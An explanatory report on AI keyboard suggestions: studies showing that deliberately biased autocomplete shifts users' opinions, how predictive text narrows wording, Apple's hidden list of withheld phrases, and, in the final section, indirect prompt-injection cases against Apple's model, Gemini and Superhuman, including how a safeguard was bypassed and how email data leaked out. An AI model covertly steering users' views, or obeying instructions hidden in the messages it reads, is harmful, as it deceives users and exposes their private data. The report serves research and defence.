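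HuoziIME's code is also public, so outsiders can check whether a version connects to the internet. Its developers don't say whether the app has network permission. If it doesn't, people who can't read code would have a clearer guarantee that it stays offline. The F-Droid user proposed that the store warn people before they install an update that adds network access. Android could show the same warning for every keyboard, whichever store it came from.

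## Experiments with deliberately biased suggestions

In large experiments published in 2023 and 2026, people wrote short essays on a web page with an AI assistant that researchers had instructed to take a side. Both their essays and the views they reported afterwards moved towards that side. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warnings did not protect them. The results therefore show what a keyboard company might be able to do with its suggestions, which may be very different from what keyboards do now.

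### An assistant with an opinion about social media

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a post on a mock-up of the discussion site Reddit. The post asked whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned about a third of the participants to write without help, another third to use an assistant that suggested text in favor of social media, and the rest to use one that suggested text against it.

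The assistant used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. When a participant paused, it showed a sentence or two of grey text at the cursor, which the participant could accept word by word. To bias the suggestions, the researchers added a hidden instruction before the participant's text to explain why social media was good or bad. They added a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, because the suggestions otherwise tended to support the other side when the participant argued strongly for it.

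Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People who wrote alone argued that social media was good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Those who wrote with the favourable or the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the view it suggested.

Participants earned a fixed fee, so some may have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, which explains part of the result. On a scale from −1 to 1, the opinions in the quickest essays shifted by 0.38. But people who spent four to six minutes writing still shifted by 0.20, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves.

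After the task, participants answered a survey question on whether social media was good for society. Of those who had written alone, 35% said it was, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The average shift was 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. A shift of 0.22 would take someone from the middle of the unaided group to about the 59th percentile. This effect is small, but it followed a single task of about six minutes.

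Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the task, because stating an opinion might have made them stick to it. They asked afterwards what participants had believed before the task, and even those answers leaned towards the view the assistant's suggestions supported. The evidence that the assistant caused the shift therefore depends on random assignment, which should have made the groups similar at the start.

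Few people noticed the bias. Only 30% of people whose own view differed from the assistant's suggestions said the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% of those whose view matched.

### The 2026 study

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, working with Jakesch, Bhat and three others, published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. It consisted of two experiments with 2,582 participants. The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before they collected the data.

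In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions of about 24 words from a GPT-3.5 model that favoured the tests. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide the study's purpose.

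On a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), people who had seen the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who had written alone, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. An average shift of half a point could mean that half the group moved by one step, or that one person in eight went from "no" to "yes".

About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of the suggested words, yet their opinions shifted too. This suggests that reading a suggestion can be enough to shift someone's opinion, although the people who chose not to accept any may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their answers.

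The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the autocomplete. The study's preprint, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concludes that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain their influence. But people read the list before writing, while the suggestions kept appearing as they wrote, so the difference could come from the timing, the repetition or the experience of writing with an assistant.

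In the second experiment, the researchers fixed the main weakness of the 2023 test by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now using GPT-4, took a liberal position on some topics and a conservative one on others. When one participant began with "In my view", for example, the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment.

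Participants who had the assistant shifted from their earlier opinions towards the view its suggestions favoured, while the control group did not. According to Science News, roughly three-quarters of the assistant users called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others right afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said "Nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Science News likens the warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but Naaman says it was more specific because it told people that this assistant was biased, which makes the warning's failure more worrying.

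Naaman also told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election. The experiments don't show that suggestions could do this, because they measured opinions on issues, and someone who moves half a point on fracking may still vote for the same candidate. But he is right that scale matters. A model with millions of users would push them all in the same direction, so the effects would not cancel out.

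### How a suggestion displaces the writer's own idea

The 2026 experiments were not designed to show why opinions shifted. Williams-Ceci suggested several possible explanations to Dolan. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, or infer their opinions from it. The assistant's arguments may also come to mind more easily afterwards.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier step, how suggestions affect the ideas people have while writing. Nineteen people did the social media task with a biased assistant. Immediately afterwards, the researchers showed each person a replay of their session, pausing it to ask what they had been thinking.

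People usually start an essay by searching their memory for experiences and arguments. The assistant interrupted this search by showing a suggestion after about two seconds without typing, when writers are often thinking. One participant said, "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." This participant began to type faster to keep the suggestions from appearing.

Participants then tended to ask themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, which is easier than thinking of something to say. Many accepted sentences they would not have written but had no objection to. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms because they "weren't wrong".

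People often reworded the suggestions they had accepted or added examples from their own lives, while keeping the assistant's basic idea. This made the text feel like their own. They also felt in control because they could reject or change anything, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them. People who disagreed with a suggestion sometimes wrote a rebuttal, so the assistant still influenced their choice of topic.

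Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing". To look for it on a larger scale, they analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, using language models to sort the suggestions and essays into 20 topics. The critical assistant often suggested text about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and its users wrote more about these subjects than people who wrote without an assistant.

If a participant had seen at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were almost four times as high. When the researchers counted only the words participants had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. For example, if 20% of people would have mentioned addiction without a suggestion, multiplying the odds by four would raise that to about 50%, and multiplying them by 1.65 would raise it to about 29%.

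These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence. The assistant continued whatever the person had written, so someone already writing about addiction would get more suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not strictly causal. The differences between the groups are better evidence, because participants did not choose which assistant they got.

People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from its suggestions but finished only about 7% sooner than those who wrote alone. The researchers estimate from the logs that people with an assistant spent at least 37 to 42 seconds of a four-minute session evaluating suggestions.

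### From an essay page to a phone keyboard

A keyboard model without instructions to take a side would favor one view much less consistently than these assistants. In the 2023 test, judges found that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended view. Jakesch and colleagues chose such a strong bias to see what was possible. But their participants used the assistant once, while people use a keyboard every day.

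The task also gave the assistants an unusually good opportunity to influence participants, because it asked for an opinion on a public issue. A suggestion can influence little in a text that says "running late", but it could have more influence if a relative asks Lena how she will vote in a referendum. Gboard's Personalized suggestions can draft a whole reply from the conversation on the screen, possibly before she has thought of her own. The interviews suggest that this could affect her more than a suggestion in mid-sentence, but the experiments did not test it. She would also know the relative, and might choose her words more carefully than a paid participant replying to a stranger.

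Longer suggestions seem to have more influence, at least on the text. *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reports that paragraph-length suggestions affected the finished piece more than sentence-length ones. If longer suggestions do have more influence, the results of the opinion experiments apply better to drafted replies than to ordinary word prediction.

Baumler and Daumé (2024), in *When Stereotypes GTG*, tested single-word suggestions on phones. They had 414 people each write seven short stories on a web page that imitated a phone keyboard with three predicted words. For most participants, the model predicting the words followed hidden instructions, for example to suggest that a doctor in the story was a man, or that the doctor was a woman. The others got no predictions. The table shows how many male characters people wrote for every female one.

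| Character | No suggestions | Model suggested a man | Model suggested a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

Suggesting a man made no statistically significant difference, but this doesn't show that stereotyped suggestions are harmless. Only 74 people wrote without suggestions, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Their stories also had so few women that the number could not have fallen much.

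Suggesting a woman did change the stories significantly, although men still outnumbered women. People also resisted these suggestions more. Baumler and Daumé estimate that a model would have to suggest a woman 52% of the time for women to make up 26% of the detectives in the stories, their actual share in the United States.

Single-word suggestions on a phone can therefore influence details that the writer hasn't decided. Someone texting about their own doctor already knows whether the doctor is a woman, so a wrong suggestion would have less effect. The experiment did not test whether the suggestions changed what participants believed about men and women.

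Researchers do not know how long the changes in opinion last. The 2026 study measured only short-term effects, and Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their own experiment was probably temporary. The effects of daily exposure might add up over months, or people might learn to ignore the suggestions. A test would need to follow the same people for weeks and ask for their opinions again after they had stopped using the assistant.

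Another limit is that participants in the 2023 test came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and about six in ten leaned liberal. Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman worked on both opinion experiments and on the interviews, so a repeat by an unconnected team would make the findings more convincing. Still, the second experiment of 2026 found the same pattern on four new topics and with a newer model, so the first result is unlikely to have been a fluke.

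### Telling people about the model's values

The failed warnings told people that the assistant was biased. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, gave people more detail. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer 15 questions from an international survey of values, such as how important religion and politics are, and showed participants its answers as bar charts. The 149 participants, from India and the United States, then wrote about subjects such as their favourite food, with suggestions of up to ten words from the same model.

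The model supplied 36% of the finished text for people who saw no chart and 24% for people who saw the chart before writing or answering any questions about their own values. The second group's essays also resembled one another less. Two other groups answered the questions first, and people in one of them saw their own answers next to the model's. Neither group relied significantly less on the model than people who saw no chart.

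The significant result is less certain than it looks. The statistical test appears to treat each person's two essays as coming from different people, which overstates the evidence. Most of the suggestions were also neutral on the values in the chart, so the chart may have worked mainly by reminding people that the text came from a biased machine.

Gao and colleagues measured how much suggested text people used but did not measure their opinions. In the 2026 opinion study, even people who accepted no suggestions shifted towards the assistant's side. A chart might therefore help Lena sound more like herself without protecting her opinions.

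### Choosing and testing the model

Removing the bias may work better than warning people about it. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had 123 students write career plans for fictional graduates. Some students wrote alone, and the others used a chat assistant that had hidden instructions either to follow gender stereotypes or to consider only the graduate's experience and skills. The researchers used software to find sentences that stressed achievement and independence.

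When students wrote alone, the share of such sentences was 12 percentage points higher in plans for men than in plans for women. The biased assistant widened the gap to 24 points, mainly because plans for women contained fewer of these sentences. With the neutral assistant, the gap was 3 points and not statistically significant. Each combination of assistant and graduate's gender had only about 20 essays, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

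Hossain and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment in German, in which an assistant had no measurable effect on gender bias in students' writing. The assistant's suggestions had no measurable bias to pass on. This result is encouraging for companies that take care over their models.

A model can be neutral between men and women but still skewed towards one kind of work. When the neutral model in the career experiment wrote plans by itself, it recommended jobs done mostly by men in 67.5% of cases, for male and female graduates alike.

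Outside testers could check a keyboard for bias much as Jakesch and colleagues checked their own assistant. They would type many different openings, collect the suggestions and ask independent judges which side each one supported. They would not need to see the company's hidden instructions, but they would have to cover many topics, and the suggestions might change with each user's typing history.

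A company that runs its model on a server could also change the instructions without updating the app. A model stored on the phone is easier to test because it stays the same until the next update.

Keyboard designers could also interrupt people less. Bhat and colleagues recommend showing text at the cursor only when the writer's direction is clear, and moving suggestions that might change the topic to a less prominent place. A phone has little space for that, but a keyboard could wait until the user asks for help. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. A button that rewrites Lena's draft fits this habit better than one that writes her first sentence, although a biased model could still change her meaning in the rewrite.

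### Whether EU law would ban a biased keyboard

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some forms of manipulation since February 2025, and companies that break this rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5 covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique also meets these conditions:

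- It aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It causes them to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to them or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

Suggested text is visible, so it is not subliminal in the ordinary sense. But the Act's preamble describes manipulative techniques as ones that people are not aware of, or cannot resist even when they are aware of them. That description would fit well if a company secretly instructed its keyboard to suggest text that favors one side, and the failed warnings would be useful evidence. It would fit less well if a model picked up its bias from its training data without the company's knowledge. The company does not have to intend the harm, but a regulator would still have to show that the technique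 was manipulative.

The condition about decisions is harder to meet. The opinion experiments measured essays and survey answers, and a shift of half a point on a five-point scale may not change what anyone does. A regulator would need evidence that suggestions had changed a choice, such as what people bought or how they voted.

Significant harm is even harder to prove when a keyboard shifts political opinions. The preamble refers in particular to harm to physical health, psychological health and financial interests. If a keyboard repeatedly suggested to Lena that biopsies were unnecessary and she cancelled hers, the harm would be plain. It would be hard to call a slightly more favourable opinion of fracking significant harm to the person who holds it. The Act also counts harm to groups, so small shifts among millions of people could matter in a referendum, but someone would have to show that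 the keyboard was likely to change the result.

The Act has a separate high-risk category for systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. This category imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight instead of a ban. Whether a system belongs in it depends largely on the purpose its maker states, and a company secretly steering voters would be unlikely to disclose that purpose.

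## What ordinary suggestions do to people's writing

Suggestions can change people's writing even when nobody has told the model to take a side. In experiments, people who used ordinary suggestions wrote shorter, more predictable sentences and made fewer typing mistakes. A keyboard can also influence writing by leaving words out of its suggestions. In November 2026, a researcher published thousands of phrases that Apple's iPhone keyboard will not suggest, though people can still type them letter by letter.

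### Restaurant reviews that leaned positive

For *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (2018), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos trained a phrase predictor on restaurant reviews from Yelp. Most online reviews are favourable, so they used equal numbers of reviews at each star rating from one to five. They then simulated retyping other reviews and asked people to compare the predictor's phrases with what the reviewers had written. At the start of a sentence, the predictor's phrase was more positive than the reviewer's in 164 of 263 cases.

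Balancing the star ratings had therefore not removed the bias. The researchers suspected that even one-star reviews often contain pleasant phrases, such as "a friend recommended this to me". When they repeated the test with single words, they found no clear bias toward positive or negative wording.

The researchers then skewed the suggestions on purpose to see whether a bias in them affects what people write. Thirty-eight people each reviewed four restaurants on their own phones, two with positive suggestions and two with negative ones. Judges rated the positive content of each review on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with positive suggestions and 0.98 with negative ones, a difference of about three-quarters of what the researchers would expect from one extra star.

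The experiment included no reviews written without suggestions, and even the "negative" suggestions were slightly positive on average. It shows that the tone of suggestions matters, but not how much an ordinary keyboard's suggestions change what people write.

The participants also commented more favourably on the positive suggestions. A company that tests two versions of a keyboard and keeps the one people prefer could end up with the more biased version.

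### Captions that lost a word

In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) asked 109 people to caption 12 photos each on a simplified phone keyboard. The keyboard always showed three predicted words for four of the captions, showed none for another four, and showed them only when the model was fairly confident for the remaining four.

| Suggestions | Words per caption | Words the model had not predicted |
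|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.6 | 6.7 |
| Always | 13.9 | 5.6 |
| Only when confident | 13.4 | 5.8 |

The researchers counted a word as predicted if the model would have offered it before the writer typed its first letter, whether or not the writer could see the suggestions. People who saw suggestions used about one fewer unpredicted word per caption.

Some writers may have replaced a specific word with a suggested one, such as "hitter" with "man". Others may have skipped a word. Someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" among the suggestions, tap it and leave out "green". The researchers found that 69% of the captions written without suggestions contained at least one place where a word could have been skipped this way. Captions written with suggestions also seemed to have fewer adjectives, but the researchers looked for this only after seeing the data.

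Hiding the less confident suggestions did not restore the lost words. This matters to designers because showing fewer suggestions is an obvious way to reduce their influence.

Both experiments used models that are now outdated, and the caption model was trained on similar captions, which made it unusually well suited to the task. Arnold and colleagues did not claim that commercial keyboards had the same effect, but they expected the influence to grow as predictions improved. Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-4o provides some newer evidence, since the group that relied less on the model also wrote more varied essays.

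### Why the first candidate matters

Suppose 100 people are about to finish the sentence "The hotel was". Without suggestions, 31 would write "nice", 29 would write "noisy" and 40 would choose other words. The keyboard suggests "nice" first because it is slightly more likely than "noisy". If one in five of the people who would have written something else accepts "nice", the totals become 45 for "nice", 23 for "noisy" and 32 for other words, and the lead of "nice" over "noisy" grows from 2 people to 22.

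The accepted word also changes the next prediction. After "nice", the keyboard might offer "and clean", but after "noisy" it might offer "at night". Someone who meant to complain about the noise could accept a series of reasonable suggestions and end up praising the cleanliness instead.

If the keyboard later learns from these messages, in which "nice" is almost twice as common as "noisy", it will rank "nice" first by a wider margin. Bhat and colleagues raise a similar concern about language models in general, since future models will probably learn from text that people wrote with AI.

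A keyboard's layout can strengthen the top suggestion's advantage. In *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing*, Li and Feit (2026) built a computer model of a person typing with suggestions. The simulated typist worked more efficiently when the top suggestion appeared in the text field and had a shortcut. But this typist always has a particular word in mind, so the simulation can't show whether making a suggestion easier to accept would change which word a real person writes.

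Designers could also leave more of the wording to the writer. In *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, Arnold and Kim (2025) try a tool that highlights places in a document where an edit might help. A keyboard could likewise mark "nice" as vague and let the writer think of "noisy".

### Suggested replies and the person who receives them

A suggested reply can also affect what two people think of each other. In 2023 Hohenstein and colleagues reported two randomised experiments in which pairs of people exchanged messages, some with suggested replies available. The suggestions led people to communicate faster and use more positive language, and partners rated each other as closer and more cooperative. But people judged a partner more harshly if they suspected the partner of using suggested replies.

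Ana might therefore enjoy a warm reply from Lena but think less of her if she guessed that Lena had just tapped a suggestion. She could also guess wrong and think less of Lena for a suggestion she never used. Labelling AI replies would prevent some of these mistakes, but it might make people reluctant to use a tool that helps them.

Warm replies could also become less informative. If a keyboard offers everyone "That sounds great!", Ana learns less from Lena's use of the phrase about whether Lena wants to come to dinner.

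### Whose style the model suggests

A model's most likely phrase depends on whose writing the model was trained on. In 2025 Agarwal and colleagues had 118 people in India and the United States write about culturally familiar subjects, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions saved more effort for the American participants than for the Indian participants, and led the Indian participants to write in a more Western style.

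Suggestions can alter people's writing even when each one is correct and polite. An Indian writer describing a festival to a relative might accept a sentence that explains it as if to a foreigner. To catch the problem, the writer would have to notice what the sentence left out, which is harder than spotting a wrong word.

A personalised model might reduce the drift by learning how someone writes, but that requires a larger typing memory. A model trained on more writing from India would need less information about each person, but it could still favour the country's most common style.

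### What people gain

Li and Feit explain that word suggestions first appeared in communication devices, particularly for people with physical disabilities. For someone who finds each key press slow or painful, it may be reasonable to accept a shorter message in order to finish it.

In the caption experiment, suggestions also sped up typing overall. Slower typists gained the most, and a few of the fastest typed more slowly with suggestions. About 17% of the captions written without suggestions contained a typo, compared with about 6% of those written with suggestions always on. The difference would probably be smaller on an ordinary phone, because the test keyboard had no autocorrect. Participants also found writing with suggestions less tiring, mentally and physically.

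People also use suggestions for spelling, capital letters and apostrophes. Some look at the list just to check how to spell a word and then type it themselves, but even looking up at the list interrupts typing. Li and Feit cite research in which choosing a suggestion took up to three times as long as an ordinary key press, so tapping one to save a single letter usually wastes time.

Predictable wording can be useful to someone writing in a second language. Arnold and colleagues point out that a model biased towards the usual language of a subject could help learners write more appropriately. A person emailing a landlord in their third language may want the standard phrase but prefer their own voice when writing to a friend, so a single setting for all messages is a poor fit.

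### The phrases Apple's keyboard withholds

In September 2026 Derik Kauffman, an independent researcher, noticed that his iPhone had trouble when he swiped "white man" but not "black man". He traced the problem to data inside the keyboard and published his findings on a website, Swipeblocked. The site lists 4,513 English phrases from iOS 27.0 and reports similar lists for 27 other languages and scripts.

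Most of the phrases are vulgar or offensive, or concern drugs, sex or violence. Others are political, including "Tibetan independence", "United Ireland" and "Kashmir dispute". The lists are sometimes inconsistent. The English list includes "read gay smut", for example, but not "read smut".

The keyboard never predicts a listed phrase. It also replaces most listed phrases when someone swipes, or slides a finger from letter to letter. In a Reuters test, swiping "United Ireland" often produced "United Iceland". People can always type a listed phrase one letter at a time.

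If a keyboard won't suggest a phrase, the writer is no worse off than without predictions. But if it replaces a swiped word, it changes what the writer chose, and they may send the mistake without noticing. In 2023 Apple announced that autocorrect would stop making one such replacement, which changed a common expletive to "ducking" (Fortune, 2023).

The evidence that the list exists is strong. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Apple's predictive text restrictions include political terms*, which carries the Reuters report, an engineer at another company independently recovered the list and got a near-perfect match. Every phrase Reuters tried was hard to swipe or missing from the suggestions.

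The list's contents are slightly less certain, because Apple stores a 32-bit fingerprint of each phrase instead of its text. Kauffman generated possible phrases and checked whether their fingerprints matched. With 4,513 of about 4.3 billion possible fingerprints on the list, a random phrase has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of matching by accident. *Phrases excluded from iPhone keyboard suggestions and swipe typing* (2026) reports 176 meaningless English strings that match this way, which the iPhone also blocks.

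Apple did not comment on the list or explain the political entries. It told Reuters that people can always type specific words and override predictions, and that the keyboard avoids suggestions that might be inappropriate or offensive.

That is a good reason to keep slurs out of the suggestion bar, where a careless tap could send one to a colleague. It also partly supports the limits on swiping, because a keyboard can misread a swipe. But it doesn't explain why the keyboard should produce the word "Iceland" when someone wants to write about Irish politics.

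Swipeblocked cautions that a phrase's presence on the list does not show why Apple added it. Apple blocked "President Trump" and "President Bush" in a 2022 update and unblocked both in iOS 26.3. The list had about 1,700 English phrases in 2020 and has grown overall since then.

The practice is older. Techlicious describes an earlier analysis by The Daily Beast, which found more than 14,000 words that the iPhone would not offer as corrections. Most were obscure, but "abortion", "rape" and "suicide" were among them. Someone who misspelled one of these words while asking for help would have had to correct it themselves.

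### When "you can still type it" is not enough

Apple's point about typing is right for most people writing in English. It is weaker for someone who relies on swiping or suggestions because of a disability, since typing each letter may take them much longer.

Swipeblocked reports that Apple's keyboard still offers listed Chinese terms as candidates, such as 六四 (June Fourth, the date of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown), but stops predicting the next word once the user picks one. Withholding the candidates themselves could amount to a ban, because someone who types pinyin would have no easy way to write the missing terms.

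Nobody has shown that the list changes what iPhone users write or think. The caption experiment suggests that people favour words a keyboard offers, which would put a withheld phrase at a small disadvantage, but the researchers did not test withheld phrases. Someone determined to write "Tibetan independence" will type it, though a person with no strong preference between two phrases may take the easier one.

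An EFF lawyer told Reuters that users should know about the list of excluded phrases and be able to customise it. According to *Phrases excluded from iPhone keyboard suggestions and swipe typing*, Apple's support page still showed no such setting on November 15. Apple could also let people unlock a phrase by using it. Its keyboard already suggests a vulgar word after someone types it three times, though it never suggests words that Apple labels offensive.

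### Measurements a keyboard maker could publish

A keyboard maker could measure drift by turning suggestions off for a small, randomly chosen group of willing users and comparing their writing with everyone else's. The phones could do the counting and send only noisy totals, so the company wouldn't need to read the messages. The most useful results would be:

- **Wording:** message length, the share of words the model would have predicted, and the amount of positive language, with separate figures for each language and country.
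- **Ranking:** how much more often people use a word when it comes first. The keyboard could swap two almost equally likely candidates at random to find out.
- **Replies:** how often people send a suggested reply unchanged, edit it or delete it. If people in India rewrite far more of the suggestions than people in the United States, the model probably suits them less well.
- **Omissions:** the number of withheld phrases in each category, the changes in each update, and how often people retype a word after the keyboard has replaced it.

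A company might reasonably hesitate to publish the phrases it withholds, since any of them could start an argument and many are obscene. It could instead let people look up a phrase and ask for a review. Apple kept its list secret but faced an argument anyway, because Kauffman found the list.

Outsiders can already do some of this work by retyping public texts and comparing the suggestions with the original words, as Arnold and colleagues did, or by trying pairs such as "white man" and "black man". Testing will be harder for keyboards that draft whole replies. A language model can avoid a subject without any list of banned phrases, and a fluent reply that leaves the subject out contains no telltale word like "Iceland" for the user to notice. Testers would need to give the keyboard many pairs of messages that differ only in the subject and check whether its drafts answer both equally fully.

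## Hidden instructions in text that a keyboard model reads

The sender of a message can include instructions meant for the recipient's AI, and a keyboard model that reads the message may follow them. As of early December 2026, no known public report shows anyone doing this to a keyboard, in an attack or a test. Researchers have made Apple's on-device model, Google's Gemini assistant and an email app owned by Grammarly follow injected instructions. The companies fixed those flaws, but many security experts doubt that anyone can remove the underlying weakness.

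### Why a model can obey a message

In a May 2026 test version of Gboard, Android Authority found guidelines from Google telling the model to act as an "expert writing coach and text editor". If Lena asks for a reply, the model might receive similar guidelines, followed by her draft and then Ana's messages from the screen, as one stream of text. The model's design does not guarantee that it will follow Google's instructions and treat Ana's messages only as text to reply to.

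In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate could hide text in a CV telling the model to approve it. This kind of prompt injection is called indirect because the candidate never touches the recruiter's system.

Databases once had a similar problem. People could type commands into a web form, and the database would run them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. David C, a technical director at the centre, writes that current language models have no such separation.

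### What outsiders can put in front of the model

The most obvious route for hidden instructions is a message on the screen. Gboard's Personalized suggestions use a snapshot of the conversation, so anyone who can message Lena or post in one of her group chats can add text that the model reads. *PerceptFence* (2026), a paper about assistants that watch a shared screen, calls on-screen text a particularly direct route because the assistant reads whatever the screen displays.

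Lena can also give the model the text herself. If she pastes three paragraphs from a web page and asks the keyboard to shorten them, the model reads all three, even if she has only skimmed the first. Text in a shared document could also reach the model if the keyboard reads the screen while she writes a comment. 9to5Google mentions only messaging apps as sources of screen context for Gboard, so Gboard may not read shared documents this way.

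A model that follows a hidden instruction could change a draft or a suggested reply. If the keyboard has a typing memory, the instruction might also affect what it stores.

### Whether attackers are using the technique

The lack of reports about keyboards is only mildly reassuring, because the Gboard feature that reads conversations is just months old. Better evidence comes from the web. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) searched monthly archives of 2 to 3 billion public pages for hidden instructions.

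Many of the hidden instructions found were pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, or requests for AI tools to stay away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these looked like experiments and were unlikely to work. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though from a small base.

The search began with well-known phrases, so it could have missed less common wording. The archive also left out most social media and contained none of the private messages that a keyboard would read. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as AI systems become more capable.

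### Apple's on-device model

The case closest to a writing tool is an attack on Apple's on-device model. *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, from the security conference organiser RSAC, reports that RSAC's researchers made the model follow their instructions in 76% of tests with 100 random prompts. They combined a technique that makes a model obey with another that gets past Apple's filters.

The demonstration only made the model swear at the user, but RSAC warns that an attacker could have manipulated any data available to an app that used the model, such as fitness records or family videos. daily.dev's *Security researchers tricked Apple Intelligence into cursing* adds that the method could silently create or change contacts. A changed contact would be more dangerous than an insult, because a wrong phone number under a familiar name looks normal.

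SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* notes that Apple Intelligence also powers the writing tools throughout Apple's systems, and heise's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* links the manipulated output to text editing. But RSAC itself describes an attack on the model that Apple makes available to apps, so the 76% doesn't show how often a hidden instruction in a message would change a rewritten draft.

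RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and 1 million people were using apps that exposed them to the attack. It based this on the number of App Store reviews, assuming that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one.

The researchers reported the method to Apple on October 15, 2025, and Apple added protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. RSAC saw no sign that attackers had used the method. RSAC doesn't report a success rate against the updated systems.

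### Assistants that summarise email

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 2025) describes a flaw that a researcher reported through 0DIN, Mozilla's reward programme for AI vulnerabilities. An email could contain text that the recipient couldn't see but Gemini could read. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini added a false security warning that seemed to come from Google.

The example warned of a stolen password and gave a support phone number, according to TechBriefly's *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature* (2025). Google said it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of real attacks.

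That attack worked only if the recipient believed the warning. A flaw in Superhuman, an email app that Grammarly had recently bought, required less from the victim. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how, when a user asked the AI assistant to summarise recent mail, a malicious email made the assistant send the attacker text from dozens of other emails.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, notes that those emails included financial, legal and medical information. He traces the leak to a rule about where the app could load images from, which allowed the text to leave the app. Superhuman quickly fixed the problem, and Willison credits the company with treating it as a high priority.

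### Messages that Gemini read aloud

Gemini on Android can read out notifications from WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and other apps, so it processes messages from other people, as a reply tool does. The security company SafeBreach studied this feature, and Jungco (2026) reports in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* that a specially written message could change what Gemini said or imitate a trusted contact. It could also plant false information in Gemini's long-term memory and set off connected tools. The attacker didn't need to install anything on the victim's phone.

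Google had already added protections after earlier research on Gemini. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (Schneier, 2025) quotes that study's summary, which describes 14 attack scenarios involving emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. The researchers judged that protections could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

SafeBreach's Or Yair then found a way around the newer protections. In one example, Gemini asked the user a harmless question aloud, but its security check treated the answer "yes" as permission for a hidden action.

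SafeBreach reported the problem on August 17, 2025, according to VPNCentral's *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw*. Google confirmed on November 14 that it had fixed the flaw by improving the software that screens incoming text. The fix was on Google's servers, so users didn't have to update anything. SafeBreach found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. People who don't want to rely on the fix can stop Gemini from reading their notifications.

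### How the harm depends on the keyboard's design

None of these products is a keyboard, but together they show what could go wrong as a keyboard's model gains more abilities.

| Design | What a hidden instruction might do | What could limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes text | Put a false detail or a private fact in a draft | The user has to accept the draft and then send it |
| Inserts text itself | Change words in a message the user thinks is finished | The user may notice before sending |
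| Keeps a typing memory | Store a false fact that affects later drafts | The user can delete it, if the keyboard shows what it has stored |
| Controls an agent that acts in apps | Send a message, change a record or start a purchase | Limits on the agent and a request for confirmation |

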